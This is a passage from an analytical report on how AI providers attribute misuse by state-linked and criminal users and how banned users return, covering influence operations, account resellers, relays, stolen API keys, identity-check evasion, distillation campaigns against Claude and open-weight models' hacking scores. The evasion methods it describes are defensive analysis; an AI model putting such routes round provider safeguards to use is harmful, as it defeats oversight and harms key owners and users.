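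The users in the second case made cartoons and comments about American tariffs. They also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and police incidents, as somebody in China's public security system might. One called its fake accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. Vocabulary is weaker evidence than an uploaded report, and OpenAI wrote that it could not establish the users' "precise institutional affiliation".

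OpenAI also found that an X account from the second case had posted images attacking the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts in an earlier Chinese-origin operation had shared. It called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection between the two operations". Anyone can repost an image, so this overlap is much weaker evidence than the Takaichi hashtag, which the user had described in a private document and almost nobody had seen in public.

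OpenAI had a stake in this investigation because it depends on data centres and because a related group of X accounts was spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. A company in that position may be too ready to see a foreign government behind its critics. OpenAI did acknowledge that the public debate was legitimate, and the evidence of Chinese origin, including prompts in Simplified Chinese and the uploaded reports, does not depend on the subject of the posts. Its case is weaker for the accounts that spread the leak story, none of which had posted text from ChatGPT. OpenAI linked them to the operation because they reposted its content and because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours.

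### Institutes and journalists that did not exist

A front organisation makes attribution harder because it can employ real people who do not know who runs it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. The users who promoted it wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any sign of that from the English posts.

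The institute's website, which they had not written with ChatGPT, was less carefully written. One article called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and a German or English writer would have no reason to use it. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's expert articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including one on migration that the site credited to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

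A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia. It judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia" and did not accuse the Russian government. That caution fits the evidence, since a translation mistake can reveal a writer's language but not who is paying them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, begins with a Russian operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operation's users mainly asked ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Huo (2026) wrote for the American broadcaster NPR, in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, that these reports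 revealed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

The users appear to have controlled the Social Research Center through an invented woman, "Mia Clark". The center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Its local employees apparently did their research without knowing that Russians were in charge.

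The internal reports claimed that in May 2026 the users had sent schools in Lima an email that appeared to come from the regional education authority. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose name still causes anger in Poland. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, but it also found that the users had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned against taking their claims "at face value". Someone who wants to impress a boss could copy events from the news into a report, so a match is persuasive only if the report contains something the newspapers lacked or if the plan was written before the story appeared.

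In the Central African case, GTG-04001, the documents showed that a Russian speaker was managing a radio station that presented itself as local. They included staff contracts, a scoring system for articles, and material for the president's spokesperson and the Russian House in Bangui. Without the tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, though, the user might have looked like a Russian media manager with an unknown employer.

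OpenAI's October report also describes an Iranian operation that invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's judgement that the activity was consistent with "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", though OpenAI could not identify the actor.

### Who is the customer?

A private firm that writes propaganda for a ministry produces much the same documents as the ministry's own staff, but some details help to tell them apart. Access to closed records, tasks from officials and decisions about what should happen to named people suggest a state office. Bids, brochures and price lists suggest a contractor, though a price list does not show that a government has bought anything.

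One such list came from an account linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. The user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients and to edit a proposal for what looked like an election-interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that the activities in these pitches took place on the ground.

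Sometimes the contractor is easier to identify than the customer. Anthropic traced a platform with about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. One request was for a million artificial views for Malaysia's sitting prime minister. This does not show that he or his office asked for them, since supporters or a firm looking for work could have. The company had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

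Anthropic linked another account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. It could compare the user's work with a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files. The customers were probably in the Gulf, because the user's Arabic briefings read like government reports and broke down opinions by Gulf nationality. Anthropic did not name any customers.

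Anthropic's strongest claim about a customer concerns GTG-84002. The user kept a master file that described a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic had high confidence in a link to UAE officials and called the operation "UAE-directed". The list of recipients does not prove that the officials ordered the work, because a contractor could send them unsolicited work in the hope of payment. However, the user also funded a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, and few contractors would spend that much without a client. Anthropic did not publish an instruction from any of the officials, which would prove that they directed the operation.

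Regular reports and approval procedures make a lone volunteer unlikely, since volunteers usually have no superior to report to and no client to bill, but they don't show that a state is involved. Anthropic linked one network targeting Iran to the MEK, an exiled movement that opposes the Iranian government. The network's users wrote "per our contract" and sent drafts to a committee for approval, and at least four of them worked for the movement's official media.

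Work that looks political or foreign can also come from private clients. A Kenyan user had Claude write batches of 50 tweets praising the energy minister, then used the same template to advertise shops, which suggests a marketing business. OpenAI banned accounts in several countries that were defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Many of the users wrote in Russian, and one in Pakistan was connected to a for-hire operator, but OpenAI gave no indication that the Russian state was involved.

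Instructions are the best evidence of who is in charge, and Article 8 requires them for state responsibility. But people mostly use chatbots to improve what they send to their superiors, so a provider sees more reports than orders. Sometimes a user does reveal what a superior wrote. The user in Pakistan pasted in instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day, and a Russian-origin user who wrote articles for African news sites pasted in detailed feedback from a manager. In both cases OpenAI learned that a manager existed, but not whom the manager worked for. The employer may be a private business even when the message suits Moscow. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described a Russian-origin operation, which had returned after an earlier ban, as consistent with the work of a marketing company.

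Whether the user is a government office or a contractor also matters for what happens next, because a bureau's own staff will probably need the same kind of report next month, while a client can replace a contractor, as Lin's unseen party could replace George.

### How far the content travelled

Both companies rate the effect of propaganda with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories, based on how far content spreads beyond where it started. It does not apply to surveillance, which has no audience.

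| Category | How far the content spread | OpenAI's cases | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese-origin tariff cartoons | Kenyan tweets |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | Iranian social media comments | LKM Company's news sites, the Malaysian platform, the MEK network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (lower end), Rybar (top end) | The three Iranian institutions, the UAE campaign, the Bangladeshi fake news |
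| Four | Mainstream media | Articles by invented Western journalists, the Rudnev campaign, the Russian-origin articles in Africa | Radio Lengo Songo |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people pass it on | Russian operation in Latin America | None |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence | None | None |

A higher category does not necessarily mean a larger audience. The Rudnev campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but the campaign reached the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. Rybar's content stayed in Category Three, although one tweet had more than 150,000 views. The scale also does not measure whether a campaign changed anyone's mind.

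One popular tweet was among seven that a user had generated with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, and the least popular had 57 views. The account that posted the popular tweet had over 600,000 followers, while the account that posted the least popular one had 827. Since the same model wrote all seven tweets at the same time, the difference in reach came mainly from the accounts that posted them.

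The two companies apply the scale slightly differently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it had found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. On a strict reading of the scale, the operation belongs in Category Two. The companies are also rating operations they discovered themselves, using whatever posts they found, so a low rating may partly reflect an incomplete search.

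The Latin American operation was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category Five, probably because a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to the story about the schools. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and found that those that got content into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the Latin American operators use ChatGPT to write campaign material. The rating therefore reflects the success of the whole campaign, not how much the model contributed.

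## Resellers, relays and stolen keys: how banned users return

A police unit that loses its Claude accounts still has to brief its supervisors, and a propaganda contractor still has to satisfy its client. Some will switch to a model they can run on their own machines. Others look for a new way to reach Claude, and many sellers offer one. State-linked users are probably a small share of these sellers' customers, because Anthropic blocks access from China, Russia and Iran, where many programmers want to use Claude, and buyers elsewhere want lower prices. This makes a spy who buys from the same sellers hard to identify.

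### The trade in access

The simplest product is a new account. Sellers register accounts in bulk, using throwaway email addresses, false identities and virtual, fake or stolen payment cards, so a customer who loses one account can buy another.

A relay makes it more convenient for banned users to return by putting many accounts behind a single address. It forwards each customer's request through whichever account is free and passes back the answer. When the provider bans one account, the relay uses the next, and the customer may never notice. The provider sees busy accounts, each handling parts of the work of many unrelated customers.

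Google has seen two hacking groups linked to China try these methods. UNC6201 tried to use a freely available script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, presumably to use trial periods without paying. UNC5673, which targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one relay, so it would lose little if one provider banned it.

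Someone using a stolen API key doesn't need to register. Companies accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, where criminals constantly search for them. The thief can sell the key or run up charges on it. As Anthropic points out, the key also helps hide the thief, because the provider's records lead to the key's owner.

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations, ran its entire month-long campaign on stolen keys, switching between them so that the attacks blended into the owners' normal traffic. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The Russian-speaking criminal GTG-50020 took keys from a company that sells AI tools and automatically switched to them from its own keys. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four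 days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. These actors were criminals and an activist, but an intelligence service could buy keys from the same brokers.

Some thieves prepare for a stolen key to be revoked. Google examined Android spyware that sent requests to Gemini from the victim's phone, and found that its operators could replace the API key remotely. Revoking the key would have interrupted the spyware only until they supplied another.

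Some sellers also cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. A customer could therefore appear to own an account that a hacker was using.

The security company Sysdig found a relay that sold a month's use of stolen keys for about $30. Sellers can profit even at a heavy discount because the keys' owners pay for the usage. Sysdig estimated that a thief could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

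University of Cambridge researchers publish an index of what it costs to pass the text-message check that many websites use to verify new accounts. In the year to July 2025, the average price was about $0.26 with an American phone number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. It was $3.24 with an Australian number and $4.93 with a Japanese one, probably because SIM cards cost more in those countries and buyers have to show identification. The index covers hundreds of online services, mostly unrelated to AI, and a paid AI account costs more than its phone check. Still, the figures suggest that a phone check is hardly an obstacle in most countries, and that stricter rules on SIM cards can make it nearly twenty times as expensive to pass.

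### Propagandists who came back

A ban can have little effect. In 2024, OpenAI banned the accounts of Stop News, a Russian-origin operation that writes articles for African news sites. In October 2025, OpenAI found the operation on ChatGPT again, and its users were also asking for video prompts, apparently to feed into other companies' tools.

OpenAI could recognise the operation because it was still doing much the same work for the same audiences. Users who return with new habits are harder to recognise, so the published cases are a minimum count of returns. It is also unclear from these cases how many users gave up after a ban, because a provider can seldom tell whether a user has stopped or is now better hidden.

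### The best-measured return

The best figures on what happens after a ban come from a commercial dispute over distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. This takes a huge number of answers, so the traffic is easier to count than a propaganda office's use of a model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer (Fortune, 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*. In September 2026 Anthropic accused all three again, along with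 Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 by Anthropic's count. The operators added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before its answer, and they used the results to help train Alibaba's Qwen models.

Alibaba's campaign reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, with connections that appeared to come from people's homes, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock. A programmer who runs coding agents all day can match that rate, so the rate alone would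 not be enough to identify such an account.

Alibaba may even have sped up after Anthropic complained. Anthropic said in a letter dated 10 June that the campaign had involved over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the rest of the 151 million all came after 5 June, the average over the next eight weeks was about 2.2 million a day. But Anthropic may since have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba, in which case part of the apparent increase comes from better counting.

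The bans did not stop the campaign and may have slowed it for a few days at most. The figures do not show how large the campaign would have been without them. Anthropic has also not published the figure outsiders would most want, which is how long the first pool of accounts lasted before the ban.

Other labs used methods that account bans do little to stop. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from relays and similar services. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own relay, which offered only American models. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax wanted to save the relay's customers' exchanges for training. This is plausible, since an ordinary relay would have had little reason to leave out MiniMax's own models.

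### The accused companies and the Chinese government

The companies have said very little, which is weak evidence either way. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, and had not answered the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when that paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request that Bloomberg sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site.

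Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, defended the accused companies, telling Chen and Zhang that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later, so Tian was not a disinterested judge. He was right that distillation is common, however. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Bloomberg that the company uses it to improve its own models, and that he objected to rivals doing it without permission. The dispute is over consent and false accounts, and Anthropic is accusing its own competitors.

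Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, and did not accuse the Chinese state of running them. Its reasons for confidence probably resemble those in the surveillance cases, because staff also used Claude for ordinary work. Alibaba's operators, for example, had it help build the company's internal systems for developing models. Zhipu's employees gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. Anthropic wrote that they switched "expressly" because they thought those models had weaker safeguards, which suggests that its investigators could read the employees' own explanation.

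The US government went a little further than Anthropic. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named StepFun and five companies that were also on Anthropic's list, and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies used "likely" as ICD 203 defines it, they put the chance at 55 to 80%. On Healey's scale, awareness could mean only "state-ignored", which falls far short of state responsibility. The agencies may also have relied on the American companies' own data, so their advisory is not clearly independent confirmation.

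China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Two weeks later another part of the Chinese government appeared to take the matter more seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) explained that the regulator had summoned all seven companies Anthropic named and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot commented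 publicly.

The investigation doesn't prove that the data left China, but the government would have had little reason to question its own leading AI companies if it thought Anthropic had invented the story. The investigation is also slight evidence against the idea that the whole government knew and approved, at least where the users' data is concerned.

### What a ban costs the person who returns

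A simple model shows when bans make returning expensive. It is an illustration, and the price in it is invented. Suppose that a new account costs *p* dollars, handles *r* exchanges a day, and lasts *T* days before the provider closes it. The account delivers *r* × *T* exchanges in its life, so the bans add this much to the cost of each one:

added cost per exchange = p ÷ (r × T)

This estimate assumes that an account costs $10 and delivers 857 exchanges a day, the rate at Alibaba's peak. If each account lasts five days, it delivers 4,285 exchanges, and bans add about $0.002 to the cost of each exchange. If it lasts one hour, it delivers about 36, and bans add about $0.28 per exchange.

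Keeping the operation's 3,500 accounts running means buying 700 new ones a day for $7,000 if each lasts five days, or 84,000 a day for $840,000 if each lasts an hour. Whether that would stop anybody depends on what an exchange is worth to the buyer. If the same exchange cost 5 cents through legitimate channels, replacing accounts would add more than 5 cents per exchange once they lasted less than about five and a half hours.

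The provider could also make accounts more expensive, for instance with stricter checks at registration. But to match the effect of cutting an account's life from five days to one hour, it would have to raise the price from $10 to $1,200. Fast detection therefore matters most, at least for a user on this scale.

A relay can send less traffic through each account so that the account looks ordinary and lasts longer. If it halves the rate and the accounts last twice as long, the cost per exchange stays the same, but the relay needs twice as many accounts at once. The cost per exchange therefore depends on how many exchanges an account delivers before it closes, and some published figures allow a rough estimate of that number.

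| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account | Added cost if an account costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as disclosed in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 | 1.5 cents |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 1,150 | 0.9 cents |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 | 4 cents |
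| Moonshot's forwarded customers, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 | 18 cents |

The figures in the last column are more likely too high than too low. Some accounts may have stayed active after the period, and relay accounts often serve several customers, so a campaign may have paid for only part of each account. Moonshot's figure is probably the most inflated, because Moonshot used a relay network. On these rough numbers, account bans cost Alibaba around a cent per exchange or less.

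The model also assumes that sellers can always supply more accounts at the same price, which is doubtful at 84,000 a day. It doesn't account for the work that a ban interrupts.

That interruption probably matters more than the money to most state-linked users. Suppose a clerk in a surveillance office sends 50 requests during an eight-hour day. Even if the provider closed every account after an hour, eight accounts a day would cost $80, which a ministry could afford if it cared about the briefings. No provider would catch such a clerk within the hour, because 50 requests a day looks like ordinary use. Faster detection therefore works best against distillers and hackers who run swarms of agents. For a small office, a ban mainly means a lost archive of conversations, a few days of disruption and the risk that the provider has read its documents.

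A provider can also make the answers less useful to the buyer, whoever holds the account. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, which makes copied transcripts worse training material. Moonshot and DeepSeek still found a way to recover some of the hidden reasoning, and Anthropic has since tightened the system. This defence doesn't hinder propaganda offices, which have no use for Claude's reasoning.

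### When the account belongs to somebody else

Stolen keys and relays may leave it just as clear that a use breaks the rules, but they make it harder to tell who is responsible. A stolen key is registered to its victim, so an investigator who looked no further than the account holder would blame a French shop or a software firm for what the hacker did.

Relays cause trouble one step earlier, when the investigator decides which accounts belong together. Sharing accounts is normally good evidence that people work together, but in the second Alibaba pool Anthropic found accounts that also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The three competing companies were using the same supplier, and treating the pool as one cluster would have merged them into a single actor.

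An investigator therefore has to sort the requests inside an account by their content. A fixed instruction that appears word for word in thousands of requests is a good marker of a single customer, because the relay's other customers would have no reason to use it. The language of the prompts and the hours of work are much less useful when hundreds of people share the account. In a relay account, an upload like the police template in the worked example would be evidence about one customer but almost none about the others.

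Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded some requests meant for its own Kimi model to Claude and shown users Claude's answers without telling them. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek did the same with selected users who reached its models through certain coding tools.

Some of these people did sensitive work. One user, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army, loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether one person was behaving abnormally. Engineers were building a case-management system for a city police bureau in China. An IT operator worked with data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and the requests exposed working passwords for a government database.

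These documents are unusually good evidence of who wrote them, because the users thought they were talking to a Chinese company and had no reason to disguise themselves from Anthropic. Anyone who wanted to mislead Anthropic would have had to know that Moonshot or DeepSeek would pass the request on.

Cases like the one in Chengdu are poor evidence about who chooses American models. The Chengdu user was trying to use a Chinese model, so it would be wrong to cite the case as an example of the PLA turning to Claude, although a summary of the report could easily do so. For the same reason, the case does not help answer the Grugq's question about why Chinese hackers would use Anthropic's model. The user also did not knowingly break any of Anthropic's rules. A ban would close Moonshot's accounts, and the surveillance would continue on Kimi without interruption.

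Forwarding also creates a privacy problem for the provider. The sessions that Xiaomi replayed to Claude to produce training data contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. These users had agreed to Xiaomi's terms but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's investigators could hardly have discovered the personal data without looking at some of it.

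### Banning organisations and checking identities

Closing accounts one by one achieves little against a relay, so Anthropic tries to work out which organisation is behind a set of suspicious accounts and then acts against all of them together. This makes it harder to return, because the relay loses a whole pool of accounts at once and can't learn from each ban which habits gave the account away. The approach is less effective when a second pool is ready, as in the Alibaba case.

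Users can discard whole organisations as well as individual accounts. GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio that used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps, operated through many throwaway organisations and rented access from Chinese relays. Anthropic noted that general detection of account abuse often catches such accounts without anyone investigating what the customer does.

A ban on an organisation also does more damage when the attribution is wrong. If a hacker is using a company's stolen key, closing the company's account cuts off the victim's staff and products. Cancelling the key and telling the owner would stop the hacker just as well. This is one of the few cases where a provider needs to know who the user is before it acts.

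Anthropic's other main response is an identity check, which its systems can require when they detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Anthropic bans users who fail to verify their identity. Unlike a ban, a check gives honest customers who look suspicious a way to keep their accounts. It should also make accounts more expensive, as the Japanese phone prices suggest.

Determined criminals already get around identity checks on other services. GTG-50020 automated the process of passing these checks on trading sites and marketplaces to build a stock of verified accounts. It also lured people into completing a genuine check and then took over the verified session. The name a provider gets from a check may therefore belong to another victim. This is the same kind of false lead that a stolen key can create, but it is backed by an official document.

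Checks also affect people who have done nothing harmful. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Two of its published cases involved researchers redesigning toxins, largely for medical purposes but in ways that could also be used for harm. Anthropic's classifier for biological weapons let most of this work through, as Anthropic intended, because it could not distinguish good purposes from bad ones. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for evading its location restrictions.

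A rule about location is much easier to apply than a judgement about intent, and in those two cases it may have prevented something dangerous. But because it applies to everyone, it also removes the civilian scientists and any dissident in Tehran or Moscow who uses a VPN to reach Claude safely. Those users are the least able to complete an identity check, since they may have good reason not to send a passport to a company that keeps records.

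Secret countermeasures are harder to justify. The US agencies suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that any ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. The agencies' advisory also described Chinese companies that run sophisticated quality checks to detect this sort of defence, which weakens the case for it. Those companies could notice that the answers had got worse and move to another account, while a student or a small business probably could not.

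Reports in July 2026 of hidden markers aimed at Chinese users raised a similar concern. A marker can help a provider trace copied text or a resold account. But a provider that adds markers based on nationality or language treats everyone in that group as a suspect, and language was one of the weakest clues in the worked example. A Chinese speaker in Singapore or Vancouver, where access is legitimate, could not object to a marker they did not know about.

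Mistakes of this kind also limit how fast a provider can safely act. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one in every 1,000 accounts belongs to a relay, and that a quick test catches 99% of relay accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million accounts, it flags 990 relay accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so about 91% of the flagged accounts are innocent. If the provider spends five days collecting enough evidence to cut the wrong flags to one in 10,000, it flags only about 100 innocent accounts. But by then each relay account has delivered 120 times as many exchanges as it would have in an hour.

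As a compromise, the provider can act within the hour by asking everyone on the first list to verify their identity, then ban only those who don't. If 5% of the innocent users can't or won't comply, about 500 of them lose their accounts, which is half the number of relay accounts the provider was trying to catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the relay's customers were doing, which the provider can't learn from the quick test.

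## Open-weight models as a substitute for a banned account

A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with powerful enough computers can download them and run a copy. No AI provider can switch that copy off or see what the user asks it. The ban then means only that the user has to change models and accept any difference in quality, which is large for some kinds of work and close to nothing for others.

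### Months behind

Researchers usually measure in months how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which the public can reach only through their owners or the owners' partners. They find the closed model that scored about as well as a new open-weight model and count the time between the two releases. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January.

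The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are government bodies that run their own tests. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the leading models. Two months later it tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released on 16 June under its international name, Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as good overall as a closed model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026.

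Three other measurements cover only hacking: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The leading models since January | General | 4 on average |
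| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and open-weight developers seem to have gained more from this. CAISI noticed something similar with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI keeps private.

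The gap is also awkward to measure in months, because it grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, then shrinks overnight. For a banned user, the date that matters is when the weights become available. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but did not publish the weights until November, so for a month people could use it only through a service that could close their accounts.

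### What the hacking tests measure

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. Eighteen tasks suited a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight called for a specialist with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older.

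AISI also tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or failed to stay on track over a long task.

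Other results suggest that long tasks are part of the difficulty for open models. The Decoder reported on a Lyptus Research study that graded 291 tasks by how long they take a person. The length of task that AI could manage had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed model could.

The gap also depends on the stage of an attack. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. It was much weaker at turning a flaw into a working attack. CAISI measured this with ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GLM-5.2 scored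 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a stronger open-weight model, which Moonshot released in July. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did complete an attack on a simulated network that had no defenders. According to The Decoder, the institutes concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if somebody gave it a way in.

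Open-weight models soon got further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. By the end of the year, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither finished AISI's hardest range.

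A banned hacker probably loses less than these scores suggest, because CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, while ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. In a separate test of refusals, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten attack-building tasks. The hacker is therefore comparing an open-weight model that follows instructions with a more capable closed model that may block the work.

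Open-weight models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models could solve every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. Running a large model on private machines takes more effort. CAISI used data-centre chips for GLM-5.2, which a ministry could buy or rent more easily than a lone volunteer. Volunteers would have to use smaller models, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best closed models within about a year.

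### Work that older models could already do

If closed models can first do a task on date *t* and open-weight models can do it *g* months later, a ban deprives the user of that capability only until *t* + *g*. If *g* is six months, someone banned in December 2026 loses only the capabilities that closed models first gained after June 2026.

The five state hacking groups that OpenAI banned in February 2024 had mainly used its models for office work and simple scripts. The two 2023 versions of GPT-4 score 122 and 126 on Epoch AI's index. Two open-weight models released since then score higher: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 141 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 152. Those groups can now download a better model than the one they lost.

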